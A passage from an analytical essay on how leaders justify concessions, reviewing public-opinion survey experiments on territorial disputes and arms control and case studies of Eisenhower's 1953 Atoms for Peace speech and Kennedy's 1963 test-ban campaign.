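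The economic argument, which cited the threat of sanctions, did not help the government. If people in these experiments simply preferred a government that explains itself to one that says nothing, this argument should have helped too. Nguyen Cao offers two possible explanations for why it did not. Japan had already coped with Chinese restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that its industries need, so the public may not have found the threat frightening. Or people may have thought that money hardly mattered once Japan had lost territory.

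No reason in the table won the approval of even half the respondents. The experiment had no group in which Japan sent troops, partly because that would have brought in the United States. It therefore shows that a government that warns of casualties wins more approval than one that retreats in silence, but not whether it wins more than one that fights. Since hardly any real leader retreats in silence, comparing explanations is more useful to a leader choosing what to say. The gap in approval between warning of casualties and warning of sanctions was 16 points.

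### When explanations fail

Two experiments in Japan suggest how much the size of the loss matters. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024) tested reactions to a milder crisis, in which China flew drones over the disputed islands. By Nguyen Cao's account, about 45 percent of their respondents supported backing down without any justification, and about 60 percent did when the United Nations mediated. In the other experiment, where an island was lost, the figures were 21 and 35 percent. Mediation therefore added about 15 points in both experiments, but support without a justification was about 24 points lower in the more serious crisis. The samples and wording differed, so the similar effect of mediation may be partly luck. But it would make sense if support depended mainly on the size of the concession and a justification added a modest amount. A justification might add nothing if the stakes were high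 enough, but neither experiment tested that.

Economic arguments seem particularly sensitive to circumstances. Citing the costs of conflict helped the Chinese leader in 2015 but not the Japanese government in 2021. The lost territory might explain the difference, but so could the wording. The leader in Quek and Johnston's experiment spoke about China's own development, while the government in Nguyen Cao's experiment was giving way to a threat of sanctions from the country that had just taken its land.

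Asking the public to see a dispute from the other side can also do harm. Leaders who defend arms control sometimes do this by explaining that the rival is building weapons out of fear. Kai Quek and colleagues tested the effects of perspective-taking in parallel experiments in China and the United States. According to the summary on Quek's University of Hong Kong faculty page, they concluded that scholars had overstated how far it calms people, and that it can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat.

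Because the size of a loss matters so much, some researchers vary the terms of an agreement instead of the words used to describe it. *Is China-Taiwan Rapprochement Possible?*, in India's World, describes a conjoint experiment, which varies several terms at once and estimates the effect of each. In April 2022, researchers showed hypothetical peace agreements to a representative sample of 2,905 Taiwanese citizens. The terms included a pledge not to declare independence and recognition that both sides belong to "one China". The method would suit arms control, because a treaty also combines several terms. A researcher could vary the number of missiles, the inspections and the president's description of the treaty, and then measure how much the description mattered compared with the terms.

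### What the rival says

In Quek and Johnston's survey, yielding to US military threats was the only strategy that hurt a Chinese leader's approval. It left approval lower than conceding without any strategy did, and the drop was largest among nationalists and hawks. Quek and Johnston conclude that an American attempt to force China to back down could make it harder for Chinese leaders to do so, provided that public opinion constrains them at all.

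This seems to conflict with the Japanese experiment, where citing China's threat of war raised approval by 15 points. Both governments gave way under military pressure. One difference is that the Japanese government said it wanted to avoid war with the country it was already confronting, whereas the Chinese leader gave in to a third country that had intervened. Nguyen Cao also points to Japan's strong pacifism. If the wording is responsible, leaders can say they prevented a war but should avoid suggesting that another country made them stop. This is only a plausible reading, because the two surveys differ in so many ways.

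In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2016) tested the effect of a rival's tone by surveying a large national sample of American adults about a dispute with Russia over resource-rich territory in the Arctic. They varied how aggressively the Russian leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how much of the territory each side received. After aggressive Russian rhetoric, respondents approved less of settlements that gave the United States under half of the territory. Their approval of a president who had fought and won was 18 points higher.

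Gottfried and Trager explain this with research on fairness. People accept an outcome more readily if they had a say in it, and aggressive language makes a compromise look imposed by the other side. A rival who speaks respectfully can therefore make a concession easier for a leader to defend.

But the rival may have its own reasons to speak harshly. Weiss and Dafoe found that bluster wins approval in China, and Gottfried and Trager found that aggressive foreign language makes Americans less willing to compromise. These results suggest that harsh talk that protects one leader at home can make a deal politically harder for the other.

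Unexpectedly, approval in the experiment was highest when the two countries split the territory equally, and it fell when the United States received more than half. Respondents cared much more about the difference between 30 and 50 percent of the territory than about the difference between nothing and 30 percent.

A leader who follows the polls could therefore prefer a gamble to a poor compromise. Suppose approval is 20 percent if the country gets nothing, 25 percent if it gets 30 percent of the territory and 50 percent if it gets half. A coin toss between nothing and half yields 35 percent approval on average, 10 points more than a settlement at 30 percent, although the country can expect slightly less territory.

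If the same preference applies to weapons, equal limits should be the easiest to defend, and a president may gain nothing by boasting about beating the rival, which would count against one version of the self-interest frame. But the preference may not apply, because countries build their own arsenals, and neither country had built the Arctic territory. In research on fairness, people adjust their idea of a fair share when one side has contributed more, so a country that has paid for a larger arsenal might expect to keep a larger one.

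The rival's public also judges the leader who makes the offer. In 2021 the two researchers behind the President Richards experiment asked how Americans would respond to a foreign hawk or dove. They surveyed 2,186 people about a future in which the United States was stronger than Russia in the Arctic, and 2,389 about one in which it was weaker. In each scenario, a Russian leader known for preferring either military or diplomatic solutions announced that he would close some Arctic bases. Respondents said whether the United States should close some of its own.

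When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base out of seven, about 30 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate a hawk's gesture and 46 percent a dove's. Respondents were also 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. When the United States was weaker and Russia closed one base out of nine, the gap in trust was just as large, but believing that the dove was sincere did not make people willing to accept a position of weakness. About 17 percent wanted to reciprocate the hawk's gesture, and support was less than 3 points higher for the dove's.

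Bigger gestures raised support for reciprocating, especially when they changed the military balance. Average support rose from 18 to 44 percent if Russia closed seven of its nine bases. The researchers also expected bigger gestures to shrink the hawk's disadvantage, but found no significant evidence of this. The reputation that helps a leader sell a concession at home may therefore make foreigners less likely to reciprocate. One can't subtract the 16 points lost abroad from the 23 gained at home, because the first figure measures support for a policy and the second measures disapproval of a president.

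### How far the results carry over to arms limits

None of these experiments tests the whole situation of a president defending an arms limit. Mattes and Weeks described a president who cut back military activity, but they varied his reputation rather than his words. The experiments that varied the words concerned territorial disputes. Applying their results to a missile treaty assumes that people judge the two kinds of concession similarly. But a treaty normally requires the rival to give something up too, which should make it easier to accept than a retreat. It also lasts for years, which leaves more time for suspicion about cheating.

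The lack of opposition is probably a bigger problem. Each respondent in Nguyen Cao's survey read one explanation, and nobody replied that the government had been cowardly. Outside a survey, a rival party would quickly say so. Criticism is most likely to weaken the effects of phrases that carry no information, because a critic can easily answer them with an opposing phrase. A critic could answer "We are a peaceful nation" with "we are a weak one", but would find it harder to deny that people would die retaking an island.

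Experiments also guarantee a level of attention that leaders seldom get. Nguyen Cao excluded respondents who failed an attention check, whereas 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START shortly before the Senate voted on it. If a phrase raises approval by 15 points among people who hear it, but only the remaining 17 percent do, approval across the whole public rises by about 2.5 points. The penalty for the concession would also shrink, because people can't punish a leader for a treaty they haven't heard of. An answer given a few minutes after reading a paragraph also doesn't show what the same person will think by the next election.

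Respondents had just read whether President Richards was a hawk or a dove. Blair and Schwartz point out that real leaders adopt both kinds of policy and that the public often doesn't have a clear sense of where they stand. The 23-point advantage may therefore be near the upper end of what a real hawk could expect. The countries in a story also matter. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, argues that it is hard to capture people's feelings about a particular country in experiments with generic ones. Most of the experiments described here avoid that problem by naming China, Russia or Japan, but this makes their results harder to apply to a different rival.

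It is less certain whether politicians respond as voters do. In the 2021 experiments on foreign hawks and doves, respondents who resembled political elites in age, gender, education, income and interest in politics reacted much as everyone else did. That is some evidence against the idea that only uninformed people rely on reputation. But these respondents were reacting to a paragraph, while a senator has staff to study the treaty and something to gain by withholding a vote.

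Researchers have also paid more attention to broken threats than to broken promises of restraint. In *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, Han and Fu (2025) include broken promises in an eight-condition experiment in China. Some respondents read about a government that pledges restraint in a territorial dispute and then escalates, and the experiment varies the government's justification. The equivalent in arms control is a leader who promises not to test a weapon and then wants to resume testing. If the public punishes that reversal, a leader who wins support for a limit by making it a matter of national character may find it harder to abandon the limit when the rival cheats.

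## Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, 1953

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight D. Eisenhower offered to hand part of the American supply of nuclear material to an international agency if the Soviet Union would do the same. He made the offer to the United Nations General Assembly, in a speech now known as Atoms for Peace, after a long account of American nuclear strength. Unlike the presidents in the survey experiments, he was speaking to a real rival and a real public. The delegates applauded, and the offer seems to have done him almost no political harm at home. But records declassified later suggest that he had offered the Soviet Union very little.

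### How a campaign about danger became an offer of peace

Eisenhower had made a first bid for peace that spring, in response to the death of the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin in March 1953. In an address on 16 April called "The Chance for Peace", he measured the cost of weapons by the schools and wheat that the money could have bought, and called on Stalin's successors to help "turn the tide of history". Two weeks later he warned Congress that the country would have to contain communism for an "indefinite future". In *Candor And Korea*, Ira Chernus, a scholar of Eisenhower's rhetoric, explains that the tone changed because the administration feared talk of peace would make Americans less willing to carry the burden of the Cold War, including permanently high military spending.

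Operation Candor was the Eisenhower administration's plan to tell Americans about the nuclear arms race. The idea came from a panel of consultants that President Truman had appointed in April 1952, when talks on controlling atomic energy had stalled. The United States was still promoting the Baruch Plan, its 1946 proposal for international control, although the Soviet bomb of 1949 had removed most of the technical basis for it, according to Nuclear Policy 101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021). The panel, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, warned that the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs to destroy American society, however many the United States had, and thought the public should be told.

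Sherman Adams, the White House chief of staff, saw another use for the frankness of Operation Candor, which he called "fiber-toughening for the long pull". By Chernus's account, the project had nothing to do with arms control, and the administration had decided against any serious disarmament initiative. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, opposed the frankness because he thought it would frighten people.

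Eisenhower assigned the opening speech to C. D. Jackson, a magazine executive who advised him on psychological warfare. Jackson's drafts described little beyond a Soviet attack and an American counterattack. The president complained that they amounted to "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end", according to johnw, a Substack writer on nuclear history, in *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*. The same writer asks whether the gloom was a flaw in the drafts or a feature of the situation. If the situation was that bleak, a more hopeful speech would also have been less candid.

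*A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the official account by Hewlett and Holl, describes how the plan failed. Jackson proposed seven television programmes, but the idea leaked to the press in September, and officials were publicly contradicting one another about how dangerous the latest Soviet bomb test was.

By then Eisenhower had found the hopeful idea he wanted. On 10 September he asked his national security adviser, Robert Cutler, to pass a suggestion to Jackson and Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union might each give the United Nations "X Kilograms of fissionable material", the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb or a reactor, for peaceful uses. Jackson and Strauss discussed it over breakfast at a Washington club, and the effort became known as Project Wheaties. So the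 offer began, at least in part, as a way to finish a speech originally meant to prepare Americans for a long struggle.

### Strength first, then the offer

Eisenhower made his proposal only near the end of his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953). He began by reminding the delegates that he had spent much of his life in the military, and said he would have preferred never to use "the language of atomic warfare".

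Eisenhower then described America's nuclear arsenal at length. He said the United States had conducted 42 nuclear tests since 1945. Its atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and its hydrogen weapons were equivalent to millions of tons of TNT. The stockpile, which "increases daily", had many times the explosive force of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. A single air group could deliver more destructive power than all the bombs that fell on Britain in that war.

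Next he described the limits of this strength. The Soviet Union had the bomb too, other countries would eventually learn to make it, and no defence could stop a surprise attack from doing "hideous damage". But he promised that the free world's programme of warning and defence systems would be "accelerated and expanded". Americans heard about a larger defence effort before they heard about any contribution to the United Nations.

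Eisenhower then warned of retaliation, though he regretted having to mention it. If anyone attacked the United States with atomic weapons, its reactions would be "swift and resolute". He said it was a fact that an aggressor's land "would be laid waste", but that this was "not the true expression" of American purposes.

Eisenhower then said that his country wanted to be "constructive, not destructive". He listed the talks that the United States and its allies had already proposed on Germany, Austria and Korea, and said, "Let no one say that we shun the conference table."

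Eisenhower waited until this point in the speech to propose that the governments "principally involved" contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for "power-starved areas". Each government would contribute only as much as "elementary prudence" allowed, and the first contributions would be "small in quantity".

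Eisenhower said the plan had the virtue that it could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection. Moscow had long resisted such inspection, so this was arguably the one point on which he moved towards the Soviet position. It was not much of a move, because the purpose of inspection was to verify disarmament and the pool disarmed nobody. (Kennedy's appeal to peace ten years later came with an actual halt to atmospheric tests.)

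Eisenhower's list of American weapons may have persuaded voters that even a bad deal on the proposed pool of nuclear material would do little harm, since a country with so much material could safely lose some of it. The list gave them no information about whether the deal was a good one.

### What the offer would have cost

In September, Eisenhower suggested that each country give up an amount of fissionable material that the United States could spare but the Soviets would find hard to match. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviets and still improve its relative position.

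Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the United States has enough material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union enough for 100, a ratio of 10 to 1. If each gives up enough for 20, the ratio rises to 980 to 80, or about 12 to 1. If the United States gives three times as much as the Soviets, it is left with 940 to their 80, and the ratio still rises. In general, if the stockpiles are A and B and the contributions are a and b, the ratio moves in the American favour whenever

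a / b < A / B

With these stockpiles, the United States could contribute up to ten times as much as the Soviet Union without weakening its relative position by this measure. But the effect would be brief if both countries kept producing material. If the Soviet Union made enough for 50 bombs a year, it would replace its contribution in about five months.

Strauss was sceptical at first, asking what good the pool would do if both countries kept large amounts of material in their weapons. On 17 September he advised the president that the idea deserved study but that uncertainty about the Soviet stockpile made an agreement impractical for the time being, according to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities (1953)*. He then warmed to the idea and wrote down his conditions. Since nobody could enforce an agreement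 with Moscow, any plan had to be "clearly and unequivocally advantageous" to the United States, even if the Soviet Union refused, so the offer could hardly be much of a concession.

Strauss's own plan, as Hewlett and Holl describe it, was far more drastic than the one in the speech. It would have closed all uranium and thorium mines for ten years and shut down all but one plutonium production reactor in each country. Each nuclear power would also have delivered a fixed amount of material every month to an international body, which might have stored it in underground tanks on remote Ascension Island. Eisenhower's speech proposed contributions of material but did not propose halting production, which would have been real restraint.

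Three weeks after the speech, Robert Bowie, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote that a pool "need not affect in any way the production of atomic materials" (*Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)*, 1953). He said it could well hold only a very small part of what states produced and stored.

The United States expanded its arsenal from about 1,200 nuclear warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 by 1960, and Eisenhower's offer would not have slowed that growth. The expansion was under way before he took office, as the Atomic Energy Commission's budget had already risen from $1.6 billion in fiscal 1952 to $4.1 billion in 1953.

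The Soviet government agreed to discuss the proposal but wanted the talks to cover an unconditional pledge not to use nuclear weapons. It did not take up the idea of pooling weapons material. By the logic of costly signalling, the Soviets had little reason to treat the offer as proof of good intentions, because a government set on winning the arms race could have made it just as easily.

### How Americans received it

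Most of the evidence suggests that the speech was well received, though little of it measures approval well. The next day's *New York Times* headline, "Eisenhower bids Soviets join United States in atomic stockpile for peace", mentioned the offer but not the threat. *Eisenhower Proposal Stirs Hope* (1954), a newsletter item from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that scientists who favoured control of the bomb were pleased.

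Journalists did not always accept Eisenhower's framing. When the fighting in Korea ended in July 1953, he described the stalemate as both peace and victory. Chernus found that the press rarely used the word "victory" but did repeat the president's mixture of peace and continuing danger. *Time* headlined its report "I Cannot Exult". The press seems to have repeated the framing where it was plausible, but not where readers could see that nobody had won.

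Eisenhower's Gallup ratings suggest that dealing with Moscow did not hurt him. Time later reported that his approval peaked at 79 percent during the Geneva summit with the Soviet leaders in July 1955, and again in January 1957. It reached its low of 49 percent during a recession. The ratings cover his overall performance, so they can't isolate the effect of one speech.

Eisenhower's pool left every American bomb under American control. A president who proposed to hand over the weapons themselves would probably have met much more resistance. In a survey soon after the war, Americans who had heard of the United Nations overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, though many did not understand the question (Eberhart 2020). Opinion may have shifted after the Soviet Union got the bomb.

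### Propaganda or a sincere first step

Scholars disagree about what Eisenhower wanted from the speech. *The oratory of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (Oliva, 2017) calls Martin Medhurst's work the most ground-breaking on the subject. Medhurst argues that the president successfully used rhetoric as a weapon in the Cold War. On this reading, Eisenhower wanted to make the United States look like the peacemaker, warn the Soviets against a surprise attack and alert Americans to the danger of nuclear war, rather than prepare the way for disarmament. That would explain why the speech warns Moscow first and appeals to everyone else afterwards. The *Economist* in London called the proposal "genuine psychological warfare".

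Robert Ivie (1998) takes a similar view of the April address in *Dwight D. Eisenhower's "Chance for Peace"*, describing it as a crusade against communism that the administration presented as a quest for peace. Officials saw Stalin's death as a chance for a propaganda victory. In Ivie's view, the speech encouraged Americans to reject coexistence and rely on nuclear deterrence until the enemy gave in. His interpretation fits the December speech less well, because in that speech Eisenhower made a specific proposal that the Soviets could have accepted.

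Eisenhower needed Americans to feel threatened enough to pay for defence and hopeful enough to keep going. Chernus calls the president's broader aim "apocalypse management", meaning that Eisenhower wanted to control the danger indefinitely and did not expect to end it. But Chernus argues in *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* that the rhetoric limited the president's policy options in ways he had not intended. Approval ratings do not measure this effect. A leader who has announced a search for peace may have to keep making proposals, and each new one gives the public a reason to ask what happened to the last. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, had already told the cabinet in July that the public saw "no real followup" to the April speech.

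Oliva adds that Eisenhower also had to use Cold War rhetoric to hold the country together, and that this rhetoric made peace harder to reach by making Americans more hostile to the Soviet Union and the Soviets less secure.

The Eisenhower Library, by contrast, presents the speech as the president's most important nuclear initiative and an attempt to solve a terrible problem. Some of the best evidence for his sincerity comes from private conversations, where he had no public audience. In November 1952, when an official briefed him on the first hydrogen bomb test, the president-elect said he saw no need "for us to build enough destructive power to destroy everything".

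Eisenhower expressed mixed views on nuclear disarmament in a memorandum he sent to Jackson on 31 December 1953. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy*, he thought that the American lead in nuclear weapons should not by itself determine policy, and he worried that these weapons favoured whichever country was willing to strike first. But he doubted that the Soviets would ever accept the inspections that total disarmament required, and he asked where the United States would stand if all atomic weapons disappeared.

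Eisenhower could have wanted a first step towards arms control and still have chosen one that kept his country ahead. His private remarks suggest that the offer was sincere, though by his own calculations it was hardly a sacrifice.

### Why the speech cost so little at home

The first of the four questions is what the leader gave up, and Eisenhower gave up very little. The United States would lose nothing if the Soviets refused, and only a small part of a growing stockpile if they agreed to a small pool. A larger pool would probably have hurt the Soviets more than the United States. On visibility, anyone could read the terms, including the phrase "small in quantity", but only insiders knew how Eisenhower had thought about X.

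Eisenhower gave potential critics some reassurance. He promised more defence spending, and Strauss, the adviser most likely to object, had helped to shape the plan. In October Eisenhower had also given Strauss the power to clear all official statements about hydrogen weapons. None of this looks like a ratification premium, because there was no treaty and no vote to win. Opposition was low, but that was always likely for an offer of this kind. The speech belongs with the cases in which a leader conceded little.

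Skilful framing may still have helped. Given what Americans had told interviewers about the United Nations and the bomb, they might have taken a clumsier speech to mean that Eisenhower was about to give the arsenal away. His long account of American power made that mistake difficult.

Eisenhower's reputation may have helped too. He had commanded the Allied forces that defeated Nazi Germany, and Oliva notes that more than two million people gathered outside New York's City Hall when he came home in 1945. This is similar to the hawk's advantage but not quite the same, since he was known more for his victory than for hawkish views. He had also campaigned in 1952 on a promise to go to Korea, which voters took as a promise to end the war there.

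Oppenheimer's experience suggests that reputation mattered even when nobody was giving up weapons. In May 1953 an anonymous article in *Fortune* accused him of leading a conspiracy to strip the country of its nuclear superiority. Senator Joseph McCarthy, the leading hunter of supposed communists, asked the FBI about investigating him, and in 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. He had past links to communists and had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, so his case is only partly comparable to a president's. But it shows how easily a person without a general's record could be accused of weakness. A Democratic president who made the same offer as Eisenhower might well have had a harder time.

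These influences cannot be fully separated, because only one president made the offer and he presented it in only one way. But the small size of the concession is enough to explain why the offer did him little harm, so the speech is weak evidence that framing can protect a leader who gives up something valuable.

### What came of the offer

The speech's larger consequences took years to appear and involved other countries more than the Soviet Union. Within a year Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act to let the United States supply nuclear power technology to countries that pledged not to build weapons. American manufacturers and electric utilities had wanted a bigger role in atomic energy since before Eisenhower took office. The government declassified large amounts of research, trained foreign scientists and sponsored reactors abroad, as Distillations' *Atoms for Peace* (2014) recounts.

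In 1955 India became the first country to receive nuclear material under the programme. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Atoms for Peace had helped to train India's scientists, and Homi Sethna, who later chaired the country's atomic energy commission, called the initial cooperation agreement "the bedrock" of its nuclear programme. Pakistan, which also had a Canadian reactor and scientists trained under Atoms for Peace, responded by committing itself to building a bomb. The secrecy that the United States gave up may have been more valuable than the uranium it offered, but voters could not have seen this in 1953.

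In October 1956, the United Nations unanimously approved the agency that Eisenhower had proposed, and it began work the following year, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. The agency never depleted the superpowers' stockpiles. Its lasting work has been to promote nuclear power and to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. Peter Lavoy, a nuclear proliferation specialist quoted in Distillations, regards the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, as "a refined, negotiated expression of Atoms for Peace" and the efforts that followed it.

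## Kennedy's American University speech and the 1963 test ban

Kennedy offered more at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963 than Eisenhower had at the United Nations. Eisenhower's pool would have taken a little material out of a growing stockpile. Kennedy promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not test there either. The United States had carried out 28 such tests in its latest series. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. Between the speech and the vote, Kennedy also ran a public campaign and promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests, so the timing alone doesn't show that the speech changed anyone's mind.

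### The argument of the speech

Few Americans would have called Kennedy a dove, since he had campaigned in 1960 on the charge that the country had fallen behind in missiles and had then ordered a large military build-up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy’s “Strategy of Peace” Speech* attributes his change of mind to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which left him more afraid of nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons than of Soviet superiority. A letter from Norman Cousins, an editor and peace activist, helped persuade him to give the speech.

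Kennedy and his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, kept the speech from the Pentagon and the State Department until the last moment. Sorensen later explained that the departments would have insisted on "boasts of nuclear stockpiles, and lectures on Soviet treachery". Eisenhower had opened his offer with a long account of American weapons, and Kennedy wanted a speech without one.

Kennedy began by calling peace "the necessary, rational end of rational men". He said total war made no sense when each great power had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and would use them before surrendering. A single nuclear weapon, he said, now carried almost ten times the explosive force that the allied air forces had delivered in the Second World War, and the poison from a nuclear exchange would reach people not yet born.

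Kennedy then asked Americans to reconsider the Soviet Union. He praised its people's achievements and recalled that World War II had killed 20 million of them and devastated a third of their territory, an area he compared to the United States east of Chicago. Both countries would be the main targets in another war, and both were spending huge sums on weapons that they could have spent on fighting poverty and disease. They therefore shared an interest in halting the arms race. His most important argument for a treaty did not require listeners to trust the Soviet government. He said that even the most hostile nations could be relied upon to keep those treaty obligations, and only those, "which are in their own interest".

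Kennedy appealed to confidence only briefly, late in the speech. He said that American weapons were "designed to deter" and that "we can seek a relaxation of tensions without relaxing our guard". He admitted that no treaty could provide absolute security, but argued that a sound one would be less risky than an uncontrolled arms race.

Bostdorff and Ferris (2014), in *John F. Kennedy at American University*, explain how these arguments lead an audience step by step. Kennedy repeatedly took an idea his listeners valued, distinguished a true version from a false one, and tied his policy to the true one. "Genuine peace" required only that nations tolerate each other and settle their disputes, whereas "absolute" peace was for "fantasies and fanatics". He also moved from the abstract to the particular. Listeners who had accepted his definition of peace could more easily accept the Soviets as partners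 in it, and negotiating with them would then seem a small step. By the time he announced the test ban talks, he could treat them as almost routine, and he soon turned to civil rights.

The drafts show how carefully Kennedy and Sorensen chose whom to blame. An early version quoted Khrushchev on the greed behind American foreign policy, while the final one blamed unnamed "propagandists" instead. "The Soviet drive" to impose a system on others became "the Communist drive". These changes made the speech easier for Khrushchev to welcome but kept some familiar criticism of the enemy for American listeners.

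Bostdorff and Ferris work from the speech's text, its drafts and press coverage, so their account explains how the speech might have persuaded someone but can't show how many people it persuaded that way.

### What Kennedy conceded in June

Kennedy announced two things in the speech. High-level talks would soon begin in Moscow, aimed at early agreement on a comprehensive test ban, which would include underground tests. The United States would also hold no atmospheric tests as long as other states held none. "We will not be the first to resume," Kennedy said, as quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

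The pledge was real restraint, but it was limited and easy to reverse. It did not cover underground testing, and a single Soviet test in the atmosphere would have released the United States from it. A third of the Senate had also publicly suggested the idea before Kennedy announced it in June. At the end of May, 34 senators had proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban. If Moscow refused, they wanted the United States to stop testing in the atmosphere and under water anyway, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

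Evidence that emerged years later shows that Khrushchev had already decided to accept a limited ban when Kennedy spoke, though Kennedy had no way of knowing this. Khrushchev announced the decision in East Berlin on 2 July. The speech may still have made the decision easier to defend in Moscow, where critics thought he had given in over Cuba. The Soviet press published the speech in full, and the government stopped jamming Western broadcasts for the first time in fifteen years.

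Many Americans seem to have barely noticed the speech. In the following week the White House received only 896 letters about it, and more than 28,000 about a bill on freight prices, according to the encyclopedia article *American University speech*. Some Republicans in Congress called the speech "a dreadful mistake" and the *Columbus Dispatch* called it an "appeasement cue", while the *New York Times* praised it. The day after the speech, Kennedy sent the National Guard to enforce the admission of two Black students to the University of Alabama and addressed the nation on civil rights, which drew attention away from foreign policy. The small number of letters suggests that the speech did him little harm, but it does not show that he won people over.

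### What the public thought

The best evidence on public opinion is a national survey that the pollster Louis Harris published on 8 July, after the speech but before Kennedy began campaigning for the treaty. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) also breaks down the reasons people gave for their views.

| Position on a test ban | Share of public (%) | Reasons given (%) |
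|---|---|---|
| In favour, without conditions | 47 | Find a way to end tests 16; end the risk of atomic war 11; cut fallout 10; stop world suicide 6; halt the cost of testing 4 |
| In favour, with conditions | 26 | If Russia keeps its word 11; only with inspection 11; if on American terms 4 |
| Opposed | 17 | Russia will break it 15; can't be weak 2 |
| Not sure | 10 | – |

Only 2 percent of the public opposed a ban on the grounds that the country must not be weak. Worries about cheating were far more common, at 37 percent if we combine the people who thought Russia would break the agreement with those who wanted inspection or a Russia that kept its word. Some of them may have meant that a broken treaty would leave the country weak, so the categories may overlap. But on these figures, a president who wanted more support would have done better to explain why the Soviets would comply, or how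 the United States would catch them if they didn't, than to call the treaty a sign of strength.

In the same survey, 82 percent approved of Kennedy's decision in 1961 to resume American tests after the Soviets had resumed theirs, and 45 percent gave staying ahead of Russia as the reason. The two results suggest that the public wanted the United States to test if the Soviets tested and to stop if they stopped, the same terms Kennedy set in his June pledge.

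This complicates the argument of Eastwood (2019), in *Selling the nuclear state*, that Kennedy moved the public from supporting a pause in testing to supporting new tests and then back again. Soviet behaviour had also changed, and people who consistently wanted US policy to match it would have appeared to move in the same way. Polls from before the speech can't settle the matter. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* cites a July 1961 Gallup poll in which Americans approved of testing by two to one, but that poll came before both the Cuban crisis and the speech.

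A later poll, which Bostdorff and Ferris cite without a date, found 76 percent in favour of the treaty and 16 percent against. Support was 3 points higher and opposition 1 point lower than in Harris's July poll, but differences in wording or sampling could easily explain these changes. The campaign may also have turned conditional supporters into firm ones, which these totals would not show. A popular account by Waging Nonviolence (2013) says that 80 percent of the public opposed the treaty in August and that Kennedy overcame this opposition. That seems implausible, because opposition would have had to rise from 17 to 80 percent in a month and then fall back to 16.

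### The campaign for the treaty

Kennedy worried about the Senate, where 34 opponents could defeat a treaty that most of the country wanted. According to a Cambridge thesis, *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, he told aides that getting the treaty through would be "almost in the nature of a miracle".

Kennedy addressed the country on television on 26 July, the day after negotiators in Moscow had initialled the treaty. "Yesterday a shaft of light cut into the darkness," he said. He warned that a nuclear war could kill 300 million people in less than an hour, and called the treaty a first step towards peace. He also argued that a limited ban was "safer by far" for the United States than an unlimited arms race.

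The written case that Kennedy sent to the Senate on 8 August, his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), sounded quite different. Only the second and third of its ten points dealt mainly with peace and fallout. Most of the others answered objections that a hawk might raise. Kennedy said that there was no secret understanding with Moscow and that the United States could withdraw on three months' notice. He wrote that the treaty "does not halt American nuclear progress", because the country had more experience of underground testing than any other and intended to use it. He also argued that the growth of the American arsenal had helped to persuade others that the time for a limit had come.

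The theory of informative statements favours claims that can be checked, and senators could check several of these. Kennedy wrote that the treaty banned only tests that the United States could police for itself, and that any illegal test large enough to matter would run a serious risk of detection. He also cited a report in which the responsible government agencies found that Soviet and American tests since 1959 had not substantially changed the strategic balance. He reminded Republicans that Eisenhower had first proposed this kind of treaty.

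Cousins coordinated a citizens' committee that brought together many of the strongest peace organisations. It also sought support from business leaders, who were useful endorsers because they were hard to dismiss as pacifists. Kennedy met the committee's organisers on 7 August and told them that they had taken on a very tough job and had his full backing.

Scientists disagreed publicly about the treaty. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, urged the Senate to reject it, arguing that only atmospheric tests could show how to build a reliable defence against missiles. When a reporter raised this argument on 20 August, Kennedy replied that other scientists of comparable experience, including Nobel prize winners, considered the ban "a source of strength to us" (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Four days later his Science Advisory Committee declared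 its strong support, saying that unrestricted development of military technology by both countries would in time reduce American security.

Kennedy was less able to answer a Republican charge that he had made a secret deal in Moscow. He said that he, his negotiators and the British could only deny it, and that "we can't prove it". His denial would have been less convincing if the public had known of the secret missile trade of 1962.

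When cabinet members testified in August, they expressed little of the sympathy for the Soviet Union that Kennedy had shown in his June speech. "We do not trust the Soviet Union," Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the senators, as Time reported. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that the treaty would slow Soviet progress by limiting the Soviets to underground tests, which were harder and more expensive, and so "prolong the duration of our technological superiority." In the floor debate, Senator J. William Fulbright assured colleagues that this was no "ban-the-bomb treaty," according to the Senate record *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

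### The price of the generals' support

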